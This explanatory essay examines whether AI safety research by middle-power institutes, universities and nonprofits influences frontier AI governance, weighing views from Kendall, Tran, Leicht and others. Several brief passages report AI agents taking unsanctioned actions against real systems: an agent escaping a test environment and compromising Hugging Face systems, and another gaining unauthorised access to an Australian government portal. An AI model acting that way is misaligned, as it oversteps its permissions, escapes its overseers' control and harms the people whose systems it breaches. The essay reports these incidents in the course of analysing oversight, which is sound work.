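# How AI safety research outside the leading labs affects frontier AI governance

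## Who does AI safety research outside the leading labs

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test models to see, for instance, whether they can help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. Others look inside a model to find out how it arrives at its answers, or devise training methods that make models harder to misuse. Many of these researchers work for the companies that build the most capable models. Government institutes, universities and nonprofits employ others, often in countries where no such company has its headquarters.

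Experts disagree about whether this outside research changes how the companies train and test their models, or how governments regulate them. Some think expertise gives smaller countries influence. Others think it changes little without economic power, and still others think most countries have no part in the process at all. Each view rests on assumptions about who does the research and what funding and powers they have.

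### Where companies build the most capable models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Almost all frontier developers are headquartered in the United States or China. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measured how concentrated frontier model production is by country, based on where each producer is located. Its concentration index rose from roughly 2,977 in 2023 to roughly 5,539 by 2026, on a scale where a single producing country would score 10,000 and two equal ones 5,000. The 2026 figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 models, up to July. Measured by company instead of country, the index was only about 490 in 2025, so the industry has many companies, but nearly all of them are under the jurisdiction of one of two governments.

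Training a frontier model takes very large clusters of specialised chips, and few countries have them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. Skilled people are less concentrated than chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. A country without a frontier developer can therefore still have a strong safety institute.

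Every country outside the two leaders has to govern models that foreign companies build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes these as companies that such a country "cannot license or tax". The phrase is shorthand for two limits on a government's power. A licence to train a model binds only companies within the issuing government's reach, so a developer that trains its models in Texas needs no permission from Kenya or Canada. Taxes on corporate profits also go mostly to the countries where a company has its seat and operations.

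Any government can tax sales of an AI service to its residents, and it can set conditions for selling in its market, as the EU does. But those powers take effect when a model comes to market. A government with no frontier developer on its territory has no direct way to inspect or halt a training run while the developer is still determining what the model will be able to do.

### What makes a country an AI middle power

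Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. In writing on AI, the term has usually meant the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy rather than its wealth, as a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional weight or regulatory activity that affects how models are used. Their sample of twenty jurisdictions includes Peru, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates as well as Japan, Germany and the EU. They chose this definition because one based on income would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several members of the G7.

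Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer if any developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations by 30 July 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The computing threshold comes from Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and the figures for each model are third-party estimates.

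France and Canada are close to the threshold. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release their own general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below it, so both countries count as AI middle powers. The threshold is fixed at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so as computing gets cheaper, Mistral or Cohere could pass it and still trail the leaders by a wide margin. France or Canada would then host a frontier developer under California's definition but not in the ordinary sense.

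The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but is owned by Alphabet, a Californian company. Classifying countries by where developers have their headquarters gives opposite results depending on whether DeepMind or Alphabet counts as the developer. Schwab and colleagues class the UK as a middle power, and ownership is a good reason to agree, because Alphabet has the final say over money, chips and releases. The UK still differs from Canada because British law covers the DeepMind staff who work in London, so Parliament could in principle place duties on part of a frontier developer's operations. It had not done so by early 2026, when the government's proposed Frontier AI Bill had still not passed, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes.

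### Government institutes, universities and nonprofits

A country's national safety research capacity is the people, money, computing power and institutions that let it do its own research on the risks of advanced AI. The newest of these institutions are the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models or research their risks. Some have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as its remit narrowed towards national security. UK AISI, as it is known under both names, measures what models can do, attacks them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), checks their safeguards, and studies how much a model adds to what a person could already achieve. It also releases its testing software, Inspect, for free. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026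 UK AISI disclosed nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

Universities are the second kind. One example is Mila, a Montreal research institute with ties to the city's universities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey of the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, credits Mila with leading 46 safety papers, more than Google DeepMind's 42. The margin means little because the survey's classifier was lenient towards non-corporate bodies and sometimes credited Mila with papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

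Among nonprofits, MATS led 48 papers in the same survey, the most of any organisation. MATS is an American fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Much of the philanthropic money behind such work comes from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which is thanked in 120 of the safety papers. The next-largest philanthropic funder is thanked in only 10. Nonprofits also study policy. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues came out of a summer programme at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, where five researchers coded 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in less than two months.

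Safety research inside and outside the leading labs overlaps more than these examples suggest. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 safety papers in the conference survey, about 65 of which were led by other organisations. OpenAI staff contributed to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51. Most of the recent growth, however, comes from researchers with no visible tie to the specialist safety organisations or their funders. Five of nine safety papers had such a tie in 2019, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026.

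### What the institutes can spend and what they can compel

The table compares eight government bodies. The column on powers follows Schwab and colleagues, who recorded what each body may do under its founding documents. The Canadian budget and projects and the description of Singapore's role come from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister. The Australian entry draws on Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The pay bands are from *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A dash means that a figure or description is missing, not that the government withholds it. Headcounts are missing for all eight bodies.

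| Body | Budget, pay and computing | Power over developers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Senior technical pay of $126,000–175,000; priority use of national supercomputers; budget — | None; tests models that companies choose to submit | Capability and safeguard tests, red-teaming, studies of what a model adds to human ability |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | None | Research grants; 13 projects with the National Research Council |
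| Japan's institute | — | None in law | Evaluation by agreement with developers |
| South Korea's institute | — | None; the 2025 Framework Act binds developers, but the institute does not enforce it | — |
| Singapore's institute | — | None | Multilingual model tests, which it leads with the UK |
| Australia's institute | — | None | Research with Canada on AI-generated content and on the risks of advanced AI |
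| India's institute | — | None | — |
| EU AI Office | Senior technical pay of $52,000–109,000; budget — | Can supervise and fine providers of general-purpose models | Enforcement of the AI Act's duties for those models |

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping have an evaluation body, but only the EU AI Office can act on its findings. UK AISI, for example, can publish a worrying result but cannot make a company change the model. Whether a government can test a model before its release depends largely on agreements with the companies.

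Formal powers are an imperfect guide to what these bodies can do. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the entry "none in law" probably understates what the Japanese state can obtain. The coding also leaves out whether a body has the staff or skill to use its powers. On that measure, the EU looks weaker than its legal position suggests. Its AI Office is the only one of these bodies with power over developers, but its highest pay for senior technical staff is below the lowest at UK AISI, which has no such power. The gap is specific to technical posts, since *Regulating AI Agents* puts British policy staff at $49,000–74,000, no better than their colleagues in Brussels. The AI Office's plan for obtaining computing power was also unclear, while UK AISI has priority access to national machines.

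The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has a modest budget of C$50 million over five years. It sits inside a ministry and relies on existing research bodies. It funds work at the National Research Council on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and autonomous AI agents. It also funds research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which announced ten small grants in June 2025 and two longer projects that November. The longer projects deal with fake evidence in the courts and dialect bias in language models. These are real problems for Canadians, but the research has little to do with how a frontier developer trains its next model. A country can therefore have national capacity for AI safety research without having much capacity to study frontier models.

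Schwab and colleagues argue that outside the EU the institutes lack authority more than capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they are less short of capability. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reviewed the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting and sharing AI incidents. The report used only public information and cautions against reading it as a ranking, but it does assess technical capability, which Schwab and colleagues' legal mapping did not try to measure. Most likely, many governments have founded an institute before acquiring either the means to test frontier models or the right to act on the results.

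### How much safety research each country publishes

Papers are easier to count than researchers, and the best recent count by country is ETO's *AI safety*, a page of the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which covers articles from 2019 to 2024. It counts an article once for each country where at least one of its authors works. It also gives a separate count of highly cited articles, roughly the top tenth of each year. A dash in the table means the country is not among the top ten on that measure.

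| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 100 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 209 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 230 | 4% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | — | — |
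| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 100 | 2% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | — | — |
| Singapore | — | — | 165 | 3% |
| South Korea | — | — | 99 | 2% |

Safety research is far less concentrated than computing power. The countries in third to tenth place together published 13,195 articles, more than the United States, though articles with authors in several of those countries count more than once. By the same count, they published 1,480 highly cited articles, somewhat fewer than the United States. India's output grew by 1,481 percent over the period, but only about one in 23 of its articles is highly cited, compared with almost one in five of Australia's.

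These figures are rough. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model picked out the articles using a deliberately broad definition of safety, and it sometimes picks wrongly. The data leave out articles that appear only in Chinese and research that companies and governments keep private. Some articles also lack information on where their authors work. That post, which used data for 2018 to 2023, put the American share at 30 percent, compared with 21 percent in the newer table. One more year of papers can hardly explain such a large drop, so a change in the data or the classifier probably caused part of it. The order of the leading countries is more reliable than the exact shares.

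A narrower definition gives a much smaller field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 conference papers by title and abstract, and found only 2,328 on safety. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified papers from a different set of conferences, found a similar share for 2025 (6.4 percent, compared with 6.1 percent in the first paper), so the growth does not seem to result from the choice of classifier. Neither paper breaks down its count by country.

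Of the 2,328 papers, 657 concern interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and only 55 test for dangerous capabilities. Such testing is the main work of an institute like UK AISI, but counts of conference papers miss much of it because it appears in reports and blog posts.

The national ranking may already have shifted. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, reporting on the AI Index, lists 812 Chinese and 394 American papers on responsible AI at selected conferences in 2025. A year earlier, the United States led by 788 to 322. Responsible AI is a broader category than safety and includes bias and governance, and the one-year reversal may partly reflect the choice of conferences. ETO's table ends in 2024, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changed in 2025.

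### What would show that outside research has influence

Counting papers and institutes shows how much outsiders do. Whether the work has any effect on frontier AI takes a longer chain of evidence, with four steps:

1. Outsiders produce a finding.
2. A frontier developer or a regulator acknowledges it.
3. Something changes, either in how a developer trains, tests or releases a model or in what a law or standard demands.
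4. The change would not have come anyway.

The publication counts are evidence only for the first step. A highly cited paper has impressed other researchers, who may have no say over any model. Evidence for the second step includes a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards) that credits an outside tester, or a regulator's guidance that cites a paper, though even these mentions can be just a courtesy. Showing the third step requires comparing practice before and after. For most institutes, that step depends on the company's goodwill, because they cannot order a change.

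The fourth step is the hardest, as an example from July 2026 shows. In the month that UK AISI disclosed its nineteen cases of unsanctioned action by AI agents, two frontier developers published accounts of similar behaviour in their own tests, according to Schwab and colleagues. Suppose that one of those developers then tightened its controls on agents. It might well have acknowledged UK AISI's finding first, but it also had its own incident to react to and might have made the same change without the institute. Joint authorship causes a similar difficulty, because a company whose staff help to write an "outside" paper may already have been moving towards the paper's method.

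Some kinds of evidence can help show whether outside research led to a change. If one developer received a finding and another did not, researchers can compare what each did afterward. Dates can rule out influence, since a change made before a finding cannot have resulted from it. Influence is easier to trace in laws and standards than in training decisions, because successive drafts can show when a requirement was added and whose research supported it. Developers publicly describe many of their tests but seldom explain why they changed a training method.

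Most of the available evidence therefore stops at the second or third step. The influence may still be real, but it is unclear how much credit the outsiders deserve. The test should also account for timing. If a developer would have found a flaw by itself a year later, after millions of people had used the model, outside research that brought the repair forward by a year still made a difference.

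## The view that research expertise gives smaller countries influence

Some governments and researchers think that a country can affect frontier AI without building it, as long as it has people who understand the technology well. Those people can test models, develop methods that others copy, advise regulators and host talks between rivals. Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, argued in an April speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), that a country gains leverage by becoming an "indispensable partner" to others, and she held up UK AISI as one of Britain's main strengths. Earlier that month, the American AI developer Anthropic had announced that its new Mythos model could discover unknown software vulnerabilities, and UK AISI had tested and confirmed the claim. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Kendall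 told journalists many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, credits UK AISI with giving the country "international standing that capital cannot buy".

The case for influence through expertise depends on four claims:

1. Commercial pressure leads developers to test too little, so independent testers can find out something new.
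2. Once a good method is public, other countries and companies can adopt it at little cost.
3. A government needs experts of its own before it can use its laws or its market well.
4. A country that both Washington and Beijing trust can host work that neither of them could.

No one author defends all four, and several who defend one of them are after something other than influence over developers.

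### Influence over developers and independence from them

Independence from developers is a separate goal from influence over them. Governments often call this independence AI sovereignty, meaning roughly that a country can choose and replace the AI it relies on, so that no foreign company or government can dictate terms to it.

Kendall said that Britain must both shape AI and reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Most of the money in her speech was for independence, including £500 million for British AI companies. Her plan for influence was much cheaper. The UK chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links the AI safety institutes, and she promised to publish best practice on evaluating models at its July meeting. Kendall spoke for the government of Keir Starmer, who resigned that June, so her speech may not reflect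 later British policy.

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, is almost entirely about independence. Brookings wants middle powers to keep enough capacity, choice and bargaining power that dependence does not turn into subordination. Under its industrial plan, Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool money for AI in factories, transport and health care, and their governments would promise to buy the results. EU public authorities already spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases. Testing is one item on a list of things the countries could fund together.

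The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) sets out four strategies. A middle power can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can align with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States. It can share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining products from several. The paper's definition of sovereign AI includes influence over the technology, but most of its advice concerns secure access to AI and control over its use. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise recommends that the UK and Canada combine expertise and standards to avoid being forced to choose between foreign powers and the largest cloud companies.

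Events in June 2026 strengthened the case for independence. According to Brookings, a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and two co-authors report in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). But keeping access to Anthropic's models and influencing how the company tests them are separate goals, and a country could achieve either without the other.

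### Developers have commercial reasons to test too little

A developer must provide all the staff and computing power for a test and accept the delay, but it bears only part of the harm if it releases an unsafe model. It will therefore tend to stop testing sooner than the public would want. A government institute has no product to launch and can look for problems that the developer has little reason to look for.

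In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Ha-Chi Tran (2026) of the London School of Economics makes the related argument that competition rewards companies for speed and scale, and that withholding a model's design protects their lead. Her evidence only partly supports the claim about testing, because a company can test a model thoroughly and publish little about it.

Kendall's example does not show under-testing either, since UK AISI confirmed what Anthropic had already announced. The confirmation was still useful, because a company has an interest in impressing customers with what its new model can do, and UK AISI has nothing to sell.

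Developers also know their models far better than outsiders do. They have full access to the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), more computing power, and a reason to look for problems, since they could lose customers after a serious accident. An institute with brief access may only find what the developer already knows.

Supporters can point to cases where a developer's own precautions failed. By September 2026, an OpenAI agent had broken out of a controlled test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, called that month for credible evaluations and more consistency in what they measure.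 The incidents show that a developer can lose control of its own tests, but not whether an outside institute would have caught the fault beforehand.

The claim would fail if skilled outsiders had good access to a series of new models and found no serious problems beyond those the developers had already recorded. The records would have to predate the outside tests, since a developer could otherwise say it already knew about any problem the outsiders found.

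### Published methods cost little to copy

Once an institute in one country publishes a test, institutes elsewhere can run it without paying to develop their own. UK AISI gives away its testing software, and Kendall's promise to publish best practice relied on the same reasoning. But because everyone can use such work, each government has a reason to wait for another to fund it. As a result, some useful work goes undone, such as collecting data on AI incidents or monitoring labs from outside. A small country with a modest budget could become the main provider of one of these services.

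Singapore offers good evidence that governance methods spread. It introduced its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and Tran notes that industry groups have adopted the framework as a template. Singapore's infocomm regulator and a Chinese state research academy have also mapped their AI governance frameworks to each other, according to The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*. A mapping matches the requirements of two frameworks so that a company subject to both can avoid repeating compliance work. Another mapping links Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework to the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency.

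A published test for dangerous capabilities is of little use to a ministry that lacks access to the model, computing power and staff who can interpret the result. In a report on preparing for AI crises, Chatham House (2026) describes middle powers as struggling to close an ever-widening gap in AI capacity. A country that publishes a test also gives up control over how others use it. A developer can take a British test, choose its own pass mark and release the model anyway.

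Tran would dispute that last point, because she thinks whoever runs the checks gains authority. If nobody can fully explain how a model works, regulators and customers have to rely on certificates and audits, and the country that designs these helps decide what counts as safe. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, accepts in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) that current testing tools have shortcomings, but she would rather start with imperfect tools and improve them than have none.

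Researchers can use system cards to check whether methods spread to the companies that matter most. If developers still used only their own tests years after good outside methods had become free, that would show that low cost is not enough for a method to spread.

### Governments need experts to use their power well

Teo explains Singapore's interest in AI safety by comparing it with running an airport. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but millions of people pass through its airport, so it has to care about aircraft manufacturing, maintenance and air traffic control. A country that wants its people to make wide use of foreign AI needs similar knowledge.

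Without that knowledge, she argues, a government may write badly aimed rules that slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection. She describes a 2025 Singaporean law on harmful online images as more targeted. The law accepts what online services had always said, that they were not responsible for creating such images, but requires them to remove an image once someone has notified them of it.

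The Chatham House paper on sovereign AI similarly advises countries that align with a superpower to keep enough technical capacity at home to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, so that they still have options if the superpower's terms get worse. Hedging between superpowers takes even more skill, because a country may have to make American cloud services, Chinese hardware and its own models work together. The paper names Singapore and Japan as countries that could manage it.

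Brookings says more bluntly of Europe that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management." But it uses "capability" to mean chips, cloud services, models and factories more than a team of evaluators, so it only partly supports the claim about experts.

Brookings also concedes that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies, even though it judges that the EU has built far too little capability of its own. That suggests a government can use access to its market to influence companies first and hire experts later. It could also get expertise from outside by paying private auditors or running tests that another country has published. As methods become easier to copy, the case for every government to employ its own researchers weakens.

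One could reply, based on both Teo and the Chatham House paper, that someone in government still has to judge whether a rule works and whether a foreign system does what its supplier claims. This is convincing, but that work needs only a few people who can read a test report critically, which is a much smaller undertaking than an institute like UK AISI.

Even this modest version of the view would be wrong if regulators with almost no technical staff wrote and enforced rules for frontier models as well as better-staffed ones did. The EU AI Office is the obvious place to look, because it has strong powers but pays its technical staff modestly.

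### How a trusted country could become a broker

Tran's paper centres on the idea that a trusted country can mediate between rivals. She starts from how little anyone can know about a large AI model. Even full access to its weights may not reveal why it gave a particular answer, and different methods of explaining the same answer can contradict each other. Companies and governments also keep information secret for commercial and security reasons. Regulators therefore check procedures instead, through audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Tran compares this with medicines, which regulators approved on the basis of clinical trials without fully understanding how the drugs worked.

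Neither the United States nor China can credibly verify the other's AI capabilities or commitments. A third country with respected technical institutions and good relations with both can certify systems, mediate, or translate one side's rules into the other's terms.

Tran calls such countries technological swing states. They have substantial technical and political capacity and have not tied themselves exclusively to either power, but they cannot impose rules on everyone else. Their capacity may come from research and skilled people, a place in supply chains, infrastructure such as submarine cables and data centres, or a voice in standards bodies.

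Tran illustrates the argument with three countries. South Korea delays and hedges. It sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024 while remaining an American ally, and when Washington restricted exports of chip equipment, Seoul obtained waivers for the Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China. Singapore aligns selectively, working with different partners on separate tasks such as cybersecurity or digital trade. India tries to reframe the debate. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved discussion of AI away from precaution and security and towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

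Research expertise plays only a small part in two of these cases. South Korea's bargaining power came largely from memory chips, and the waivers dealt with trade. That fits better with what critics such as the policy analyst Anton Leicht think, which is that expertise changes little without economic power. India's success was in the wording of diplomatic agreements, which do not necessarily affect any developer. Singapore is the most relevant case, although it too has economic assets in its cables and data centres.

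If Tran is right, we would expect brokers to become more valuable as the rivalry deepens. Both powers would make concessions to keep a broker friendly, and neighbouring countries would rely more on the broker's audits and certificates. However, Tran does not offer a full causal theory, and she says that later work must turn her concepts into testable propositions.

### Singapore between Washington and Beijing

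Singapore's ministers describe their aim in similar terms. In October 2024 the education minister, Chan Chun Sing, said the country wanted to be a "trusted and neutral place" for people to bring the best technology together, according to Viet Nam News' *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration* (2024). In December 2025 Singapore became a founding signatory of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. By September 2026 it was also considering an invitation to join the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. Singapore also hosts scientific meetings, including the one that produced the Singapore Consensus, a document on priorities for AI safety research.

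The mapping between Singapore's and China's governance frameworks is an example of brokerage, and the two countries' leaders welcomed it when they met in November 2026. But it mainly saves companies paperwork. Getting American and Chinese testers to share findings about dangerous models would be much harder.

Neutrality may also attract companies without making Singapore a mediator. AsiaOne's *Singapore emerging as neutral ground as AI firms navigate Sino-US rivalry* describes firms that move there to distance themselves from the US and Chinese governments. In the article, Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warns that either government might see the country as a "grey space" for technology transfers and restrict it.

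In November 2026 the US government began requiring exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore and several other countries, after warning that chips might be diverted to China. Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said that he wanted the country to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres, as The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports. Singapore's reputation did not exempt it from the controls, though it may give the country a part in designing them.

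Singapore may also have to choose between the two blocs. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter warning that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It is unclear whether the department sent it.

The United States and China might also manage without a broker. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they were exploring ways to manage AI's risks even as they competed. But their direct contacts have not always achieved much. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman writes that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents reached no significant agreement at a November summit. That might leave room for a go-between, though Rachman thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance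 of AI will make matters worse.

Singapore's ministers reply that they can work with both sides. Teo told Parliament in September that the overall relationship with each partner mattered more than comparisons between individual initiatives. Tan argued that countries can regulate AI differently and still agree on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting, and that they should keep communicating even when competition is intense.

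The case for brokerage would fail if the United States and China set up joint testing or incident reporting on their own, without any contribution from Singapore's meetings. It would also fail if one power forced Singapore to take sides and the other's researchers stopped coming. The best evidence for it would be a safety evaluation that American and Chinese researchers carried out together in Singapore because neither government would have allowed it at home.

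## The view that expertise without economic power changes little

Singapore can invite American and Chinese researchers to the same meeting but cannot make either government act on their conclusions. Some analysts think this limit applies to almost everything outsiders do about frontier AI. The fullest statement of this view is Anton Leicht's essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026). Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes the risks of advanced AI seriously but disagrees with many safety advocates about what people outside the United States and China can do about them.

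### Leicht's argument against outside pressure

Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Attempts to constrain American developers from abroad, by law or by treaty, are already faltering.
2. The US government will not let other countries set terms for its AI companies.
3. AI is now too prominent for officials to settle the rules quietly at a technical level, which is how foreign regulation worked best in the past.
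4. Openly seeking leverage over American companies discredits safety work, both in the US and in the countries that try it.
5. Safety advocates have few people and little credibility to spare, and what they spend on outside pressure is lost to better uses.

Leicht concludes that advocates in middle powers should stop trying to influence how frontier models are developed and instead help their own countries cope with the results.

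Leicht's main example of faltering regulation is the EU's AI Act. Legally, the Act sets conditions for selling AI in Europe and does not regulate training elsewhere. Leicht treats it as regulation of development anyway, because Europe is too large a market to abandon and a separate European model would cost too much. Companies therefore tend to apply EU rules worldwide, which is known as the Brussels effect. He describes the Act as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and tied to what legislators believed about AI in 2023.

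He makes an exception for the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the Act. He calls the chapter "a very effective implementation tool". But he questions whether the EU would enforce it once it became a real burden, since a developer could then use its own economic weight and enlist the US administration to get around it. He is also unsure how much the chapter adds to California's Senate Bill 53.

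This is a large concession, because the chapter is the part of EU law closest to what safety researchers study. If it is well made, the experts did their work well and the weakness is in political will. Some advocates go further and say the Act would have passed without them and they only improved it. Leicht doubts this, because the advocates helped pass the Act and their opposition would have mattered. Neither side can easily prove what would have happened without their support.

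Leicht is more doubtful about treaties. He thinks most of the people with power over AI have never heard of the campaign at the United Nations for "red lines", a set of limits that no AI system should cross. The campaign's supporters reply that an agreed text would be ready when a crisis made the public care. Leicht answers that no US government would accept foreign rules on AI in any political climate, and he expects a Democratic administration to be only slightly more willing.

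The claim about prominence rests on the history of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Mid-level officials negotiated it before many politicians were paying attention, and by the time opposition formed, companies had already built their compliance systems around it. Politicians are already paying attention to AI. But public attention could also lead to strict rules in the US. If an accident frightened American voters into demanding them, Congress could borrow tests and standards that foreign researchers had developed. Leicht shows that governments will guard their control over AI more closely, but not that they will want fewer rules.

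Leicht gives little evidence of harm to the movement's reputation. He reports that American safety advocates often have to deny wanting to import European governance, but he cites no polling or lost votes. He also says that the most damaging perception, of a movement trying to regulate American business behind the backs of American voters, has not yet spread, so that part of his premise is a forecast. He is more specific about the harm at home. Many advocates were reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the race, and he thinks governments notice when a local movement argues against the local interest.

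The argument is mostly about laws, treaties and lobbying, and little of it concerns technical research that developers adopt because it is useful. An institute needs no leverage to tell a company about a flaw the company would want to know about, or to publish a testing method that saves the company work. Leicht's premises matter more when a safeguard is expensive or would delay a product, because the developer has a reason to ignore the advice.

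### What he would have safety researchers do instead

Leicht wants safety researchers in middle powers to work on what happens when foreign models arrive there. One priority is misuse, because criminals may see rich countries with inattentive governments as easy targets for blackmail or terrorism. An American government that took the danger seriously might regulate the models, but he thinks European governments can't do that effectively and would have to pay for defences. He hopes they will develop protective technology faster than harmful capabilities spread, and he sees Europe's rearmament as a chance to fund it.

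Another is economic disempowerment, meaning that people lose their income and bargaining power as AI takes over their work. If American AI systems replaced workers in Ohio, the US government could tax the companies and share out the money, but if they replaced workers in Lyon, much of the revenue would leave France. Leicht says a middle power could do little about this. That goes too far, since France could still tax sales of the service, though the company could threaten to withdraw it.

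He also wants safety researchers to help write national AI strategies, even if this reduces a government's immediate interest in safety regulation. He thinks bad strategies are themselves dangerous. A country that expects to fall behind might start a war while it still has a chance of winning, or use economic pressure to try to stop AI development. He proposes that funders support new organisations for this work and that mentorship programmes offer places to researchers who want to help their home countries.

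Much of the existing institutes' work would fit this programme. A ministry can't prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks without knowing what current models can do, and UK AISI measures this. Under Leicht's plan, the main audience for such a result would be the home government instead of the developer. He adds that middle powers that became economically strong "might once again affect AI development".

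### Trading computing capacity for access

A middle power that gives up on shaping frontier models still has to obtain them. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* (February 2026) proposes long-term agreements between governments and developers. He argues that a country needs to be able to switch suppliers if prices rise, and needs several providers and some domestic computing capacity in case a supplier diverts scarce chips to other customers. A complete cut-off is the hardest risk to guard against. For that, he suggests secure national data centres for military and intelligence uses, with a weaker developer such as Mistral as a joint European fallback.

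By May, Leicht thought access to frontier models would soon become scarce. His *Cut Off* (2026) starts from Anthropic's decision in April to give its Mythos model only to selected companies, nearly all of them American. He expects developers to keep restricting models that criminals could misuse or competitors could copy. Computing power also limits access. An extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but every extra user of a frontier model occupies chips that another customer wants, so a large consumer market brings less influence than it used to. He also expects the US government to control who gets new models and eventually to use that control in unrelated disputes.

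His remedy is to trade computing capacity for access. An allied country would offer American companies cheap energy and favourable terms for building data centres. In return, the companies would guarantee by contract that the country always gets their frontier models. If a company broke the contract, the country could cut off the power and leave the data centre idle. If the US government tried to restrict access, companies with billions invested abroad would lobby against it.

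The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month later was an early test. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, wrote that the administration had acted over domestic cybersecurity and had not seriously considered the effect on allies. He had been right that access could vanish overnight, although Washington was not bargaining for anything. But the episode also exposed a weakness in his remedy, because a contract binds the company but not the US government, and lobbying takes time. Leicht wrote that no economic incentive "truly binds this sort of administration", though he still considered access deals the best available option.

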